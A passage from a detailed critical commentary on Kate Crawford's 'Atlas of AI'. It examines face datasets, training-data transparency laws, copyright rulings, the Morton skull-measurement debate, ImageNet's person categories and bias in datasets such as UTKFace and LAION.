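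This was mainly because MS-Celeb remained available on file-sharing sites and other researchers had built new datasets from the old pictures. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* reports at least 20 such offshoots of Labeled Faces in the Wild alone. The team also found 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb, and deleting the photographs does not change those models.

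Use may have declined since then. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng's team counted. But it relied on Google searches for the dataset's name, so some of the drop may be due to the method.

NIST only partly withdrew its mugshot collection, Database 18. In 2023 Keegan asked the agency about the database, which contained mugshots of 1,573 people, including 175 minors, two of them 12 years old. NIST paused distribution, said it would remove the minors, and told everyone who had the data to delete those pictures. The database's web page, updated in April 2025, again directs visitors to a download site and gives the same totals as before, 3,248 images and 1,573 people. Either the minors are still in the database or NIST has not corrected the page. NIST also told Keegan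 that, as far as it knew, nobody had notified the people pictured or their families, and none of them had asked for removal.

Duke withdrew its dataset after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Crawford says they showed that the Chinese government was training systems on the footage to watch ethnic minorities (p. 110), which overstates what they found. Harvey traces the research papers that cite a dataset and maps where they come from. For Duke, he and LaPlace identified more than a hundred papers that used the data, some with links to the Chinese military or to companies that supplied surveillance technology used against Uyghurs. This is good evidence that the footage helped such companies with their research, but it does not show that the government trained a working system on it.

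### Who has to say where data came from?

Crawford writes that there are "no standardized practices" for recording the origin of training data (p. 103), though she qualifies this in an endnote citing *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal she co-wrote. A datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators to answer, such as why they made it, how they collected it and whether the people in it consented. Using one was entirely voluntary in 2021. Good records also don't guarantee that a dataset was made ethically. NIST's document on Database 32 details image sizes, ages and the angle of each head, but the people in the pictures had no choice.

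Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources, when they were collected, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted work. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it exposes trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act has required a similar summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to provide one. Under the official template, large developers list the top 10 percent of web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken.

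Crawford's statement is out of date for large generative models. It still holds for much of what her chapter describes, because a face recognizer or a gang-crime classifier is normally neither generative nor general-purpose. Someone reading a summary by domain can learn that a developer scraped Flickr, but not whether it took their photograph.

### Limits on scraping

Since February 2, 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the European Commission's guidelines exclude databases that developers use only to train or test a model, if nobody in them is identified. MS-Celeb, which attached names to its faces, could well fall under the ban today, but a collection like ImageNet probably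 would not. Europe's general data protection law still applies to both.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that violate the law. Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a face search engine, settled one such case in 2022 by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

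Data protection law can also apply to the institution that hands the data over. In 2017 the information commissioner ruled against the Royal Free, the hospital trust that had shared the records of 1.6 million British patients with Google's DeepMind. Crawford mistakenly says regulators found that DeepMind had broken the law (p. 120).

Most of the recent litigation is about copyright, which belongs to the person who took a photograph or wrote a text, not to the person in the photograph. Copyright can therefore help someone whose selfies end up in a dataset, but not someone photographed by the police. American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, based largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

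In February 2025 a federal judge rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. That June another judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, a third judge decided in Meta's favor because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed their sales, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Under these rulings, a developer's fair use defense depends heavily on how it got its copies and whether its product competes with the original works.

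European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics. In the case closest to Crawford's subject, a photographer sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for copying his picture while it assembled a dataset of billions of web images. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

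## Why does the book compare ImageNet with nineteenth-century skull measurement, and does the comparison hold?

Crawford opens "Classification" (pp. 123–149) with the skull collection of Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician who ranked races by the size of their braincases. She thinks the makers of image datasets repeat his basic mistake, which was to settle on categories of people before measuring any skulls, so that careful measurement could not reveal that the categories were wrong. The comparison holds on that point but is weaker on aims and effects. Morton set out to rank people, and his work helped justify slavery. ImageNet's makers wanted computers to recognize objects, and most users of the dataset ignored its labels for people.

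### Morton's skulls

Morton sorted his skulls into five "races": African, Native American, Caucasian, Malay and Mongolian. He filled each skull, poured the filling into a cylinder to measure its volume, and compared the average for each race.

Crawford mentions only lead shot as the filling, and says that Black people came last (p. 125). This combines two rounds of measurement that *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) separates. In 1839 Morton used seed and reported averages of 87 cubic inches for Caucasians and 78 for Africans, the lowest of the five. He then switched to lead shot because seed gave inconsistent results. In his final figures, from 1849, Native Americans came last with an average of 79, below Africans at 83 and Caucasians at 92.

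Crawford's account of Morton's errors comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that Morton had unconsciously fudged his results. Gould reanalyzed Morton's figures and never measured the skulls himself, although Crawford writes that he "reweighed the skulls" (p. 126). He calculated that when Morton switched from seed to lead shot to measure the skulls, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches and the Caucasian average by only 1.8. Because seed can be packed loosely or tightly, Gould suspected that Morton had filled the African skulls too loosely.

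Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. They found seven clear errors, and these did not favor white people. Of the three skulls Morton overestimated most, he had classed two as "Negro", and the third was Seminole. The team also found no sign that he had manipulated his samples, although Crawford writes that he deleted subsamples that spoiled his averages.

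Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement could not settle the matter because it confirmed the lead-shot figures, which Gould had always accepted, and not the seed figures, which he suspected. Their logic is right, but *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) later reported seed measurements that Morton had written into his own copy of an 1840 catalogue. Among skulls measured both ways, the average increase from seed to shot was 3.4 cubic inches for 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 for five African ones, the reverse of Gould's pattern. Morton had also borrowed many of the skulls he measured in 1839 and never measured them again, so Gould was probably comparing different sets of skulls. Five skulls is a very small sample, but the new evidence leaves Gould's charge about the seed without support. Crawford cites Mitchell's article in her endnotes but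 does not mention this conclusion.

In *Gould on Morton, Redux*, Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) argued that, contrary to what both sides had assumed, Morton's collection cannot answer any interesting question about the groups he named, however one calculates the averages.

Crawford's argument doesn't depend on Gould being right. She says that the "far greater error" lay in the worldview behind the measurements (p. 127), and Morton illustrates this better if he measured accurately than if he cheated. The best evidence for her view is a comparison in Mitchell's article that she doesn't use. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann measured 248 skulls in 1836, and his data also put Caucasians first and Africans last on average. But Tiedemann never calculated the averages. He looked at the ranges, which overlapped widely, and concluded that nothing in anatomy justified placing Africans below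 Europeans. He went on to condemn the slave trade. The two men had similar numbers and reached opposite conclusions, so more accurate numbers would not have corrected Morton. Measurement still had some value, because Tiedemann found the overlap by measuring.

### How a child became a "loser"

WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one concept. One synset contains "failure", "loser", "non-starter" and "unsuccessful person". This is a good dictionary entry because it records how English speakers use the words. Problems began when ImageNet's makers adopted WordNet's nouns as categories for pictures.

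One picture in the "loser" category shows a child wearing sunglasses, as Crawford and Paglen reported in *Excavating AI*. Another shows a teenager in a sports jersey (p. 143).

From then on, developers counted "loser" as the right answer for the child. A model might learn that sunglasses or jerseys go with the word, but a photograph doesn't show whether a child has failed at anything. In this respect ImageNet did worse than Morton, because nobody had measured anything about the child, while Morton had measured a real volume, though he misjudged what it meant.

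ImageNet had 2,832 categories under "Person", including Debtor, Color-Blind Person and many slurs. Few people outside the field knew about them until 2019, when Paglen's app ImageNet Roulette went viral. It found the face in an uploaded photograph and returned one of the Person labels. The app exposed the labels effectively, but it was a poor guide to how most image recognition behaves, because its makers had trained it only on the Person categories.

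### What the ImageNet team removed

Crawford says that ImageNet's creators published their paper on removing categories "shortly afterward" (p. 141), which makes it sound like a response to the app. The team said in September 2019 that it had been working on the problem for a year. *Excavating AI* supports this by reporting that 1.2 million pictures of people became inaccessible in January 2019, months before the app spread. The review therefore began before the publicity, though the publicity may have added urgency.

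*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes two filters. For the first, "safety", twelve graduate students flagged categories that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that could offend when misapplied, such as religions and sexual orientations. This removed 1,593 categories, or 56 percent, along with 600,040 images. The second filter, "imageability" (how easily a word calls up a picture), removed another 1,081 categories, such as "monolingual", and left 158 of the original 2,832.

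Crawford gives the figures for the first filter but leaves out the second (p. 142). The omission matters because the second filter addresses one of her complaints, that words like "debtor" describe nothing a camera can see (p. 141). The ImageNet team had largely conceded this point before her book came out.

Most people who use ImageNet never use its insulting categories for people. The most popular part of the dataset is the 1,000 categories from its annual contest, and only three of those describe people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver. A model trained only on that part does not learn labels such as "loser."

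However, some developers train on the full dataset first. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 such models from a popular software library. Only one had used the cleaned version, although developers had trained 20 of the 65 after that version's release in 2021. Another 62 had used the 2011 version or company copies of it, which still included the offensive categories. Developers often retrain such models on the 1,000 contest categories before use. The finished model therefore can't output the old labels, but it may keep some of what it learned from them.

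### Lyons's complaint

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, the psychologist and computer scientist Michael Lyons (2020) accuses Crawford and Paglen of an ethical double standard, because they exhibited private people's faces without informed consent while criticizing others for similar conduct. They showed pictures from JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions, and discussed it in their essay. Lyons and two colleagues had made the set in the 1990s. One of the two exhibitions he criticizes was a Prada event in Paris.

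Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, adds that the exhibition broke the dataset's terms of use, which allow only non-commercial scientific research. He also disputes the essay's account of why the dataset was made. Crawford and Paglen wrote that it was meant to help machines recognize emotions, but Lyons says he and his colleagues made it for a study of how people perceive faces.

The journal *AI & Society* published a version of *Excavating AI* in June 2021. That November, the journal's editor removed one figure and replaced part of another because of concerns about copyright and consent.

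Critics need to show some of a dataset to explain what is wrong with it, and Crawford and Paglen covered the faces in some of their ImageNet examples. That is a reasonable defense of showing the images in an essay, but a much weaker defense of showing recognizable faces at a fashion event. Lyons has a strong case about how they treated his subjects, but it does not affect their argument about labels, because a photograph of a child can't show that he is a loser, whether or not they had permission to exhibit it.

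### Why Crawford thinks fixing bias is not enough

Crawford complains that the industry sees bias as "a bug to be fixed rather than a feature of classification itself" (p. 130). Part of the confusion comes from the word's different meanings. In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between a sample and the population it should represent. In machine learning, it is a consistent error, as opposed to variance, which is how much a model changes when its training examples change. In law and ordinary speech, it means prejudice (pp. 134–135), and a system can have plenty of that even when it has little bias in the technical senses.

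Her main example is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé with the word "women". After they removed the explicit references to gender, it still favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which it had learned from the men's résumés. Amazon abandoned the project. Crawford says recruiters used the tool alongside their usual methods (p. 130), while Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

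The tool may have predicted fairly accurately whom Amazon would have hired, which was a problem because the engineers had treated past hiring decisions as the right answer. This supports Crawford's claim that deleting a few words can't undo a history of discrimination. It doesn't support her larger claim that bias is inherent in classification, because a company could train a model toward a different goal or check its results by gender before using it.

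IBM's Diversity in Faces (2019) is the closest match to Morton's method. In response to *Gender Shades*, IBM took a million photographs from Flickr and measured facial features, such as the width of the nose and the height of the brow. Crowdworkers guessed each person's age and gender, and IBM dropped anyone who did not seem to fit one of two genders (p. 132). But IBM took the measurements to check that the collection covered many kinds of face, and did not rank anyone. Crawford has a stronger case against IBM's statement that race, ethnicity and culture "are reflected in our faces". A wide range of nose widths may help a program find faces, but nose width is very weak evidence of a person's culture.

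UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 faces, labels each person with an age, one of two genders and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others. According to the dataset's website, an algorithm estimated these labels and a person checked them. A model trained on UTKFace therefore learns to reproduce the algorithm's estimates, as corrected by someone who had never met the people pictured.

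Crawford compares the five classes in UTKFace with apartheid, drawing on the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (p. 145). South African officials assigned people to races partly by appearance and reputation, and often had to reclassify them because no pure categories existed. The classification determined where people could live and whom they could marry. A UTKFace label has no such effect until somebody builds a system with it and uses that system on people. The comparison is fair as a criticism of the categories, but it exaggerates the harm a research dataset does by itself.

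She also borrows Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people change in response to how experts classify them, and the classification then changes too (p. 139). This fits her examples badly, because people have to learn of the category or notice that others treat them differently because of it. The child in sunglasses could not react to a label he had never heard of. Her better example is people who adjust what they post so that a platform's algorithm will put it in a more profitable feed (p. 148).

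### Can classification be repaired?

The chapter leaves this open, as Brown objects, and the five arguments in it point to different answers:

| Argument | What would help |
|---|---|
| The categories are badly chosen | Revise them, and keep revising them |
| Society is unjust, and the categories reflect it | Social change, probably over generations |
| People are not things | Stop classifying people, or do it in ways that respect them |
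| Classifying is an exercise of power | Nothing fully, though people can limit the damage |
| Turning life into data distorts it | Nothing, and more data would not help |

Brown traces Crawford's argument from power to the philosopher Michel Foucault and sees an inconsistency in it. For Foucault, power has no single owner, so nobody could fix things by making better decisions. But Crawford asks who gets to choose the categories (p. 147), a question that only makes sense if somebody could choose differently. Brown thinks this makes her argument less consistent but more useful.

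Her later work gives a clearer answer, which is closest to the third argument. Luccioni and Crawford object to sorting human identity into fixed categories by appearance alone, which they call "automated essentialism", a term they credit to Scheuerman and colleagues. They found that the 158 categories left after the dataset was cleaned still included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. Every picture under "rapper" showed a Black man. The cleaned dataset also kept 25,593 images from deleted categories because they had a second label. Some pictures labeled "lover", for instance, were now under "bosom".

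They do not conclude that all datasets of people are beyond repair. They praise Casual Conversations, whose participants agreed to take part, were paid, and stated their own age and gender. They also ask for ethics review of datasets and clearer warnings about outdated versions. In *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Will Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators and made seven recommendations on matters such as documentation, consent and unintended uses. This advice assumes that some acts of classification are worse than others.

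This position is easier to defend than the book's, though it may still rule out too much. Luccioni and Crawford ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", and they are right that the picture doesn't show her occupation. But it does show her hanging up laundry, and a dataset could label that activity without labelling the person.

### Models that learn from captions

Many newer image models have no fixed list of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text from the web. A user can give CLIP any set of phrases, and it picks the one that best matches a picture. The ImageNet team could delete "loser" from its list of categories, but nobody can do that for a model whose users write their own labels.

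In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of some 400 million captioned web images and found that it disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. How often things appeared together in the data could explain between 60 and 70 percent of the gender bias they measured in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. This supports Crawford's view that a dataset carries assumptions into the models trained on it, even when nobody designs the categories.

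It also creates a difficulty for her, because Girrbach's team found the pattern by using software to label people's gender and race from their appearance, a practice she and Luccioni call automated essentialism. A complete ban on the practice would have prevented the audit. A sensible exception would allow such labels for measuring a dataset as a whole, as long as nobody uses them to make decisions about the people in it.

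Language models can have a similar problem. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Xuechunzi Bai et al., 2025) tested eight models trained to avoid open prejudice. The models still linked social groups with stereotypes in indirect tests, such as matching words with groups. Those models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones, but the results are a reason to test for more than openly offensive answers.

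### What European law forbids

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, a shop could not use its cameras to guess which customers are Muslim or gay.

The ban does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so it would probably allow an audit like Girrbach's and a dataset with race labels like UTKFace. It also doesn't list gender, age or disability among the forbidden inferences. The law therefore allows much of the labeling that Crawford objects to, and mainly prohibits using a system to infer a sensitive trait about a particular person.
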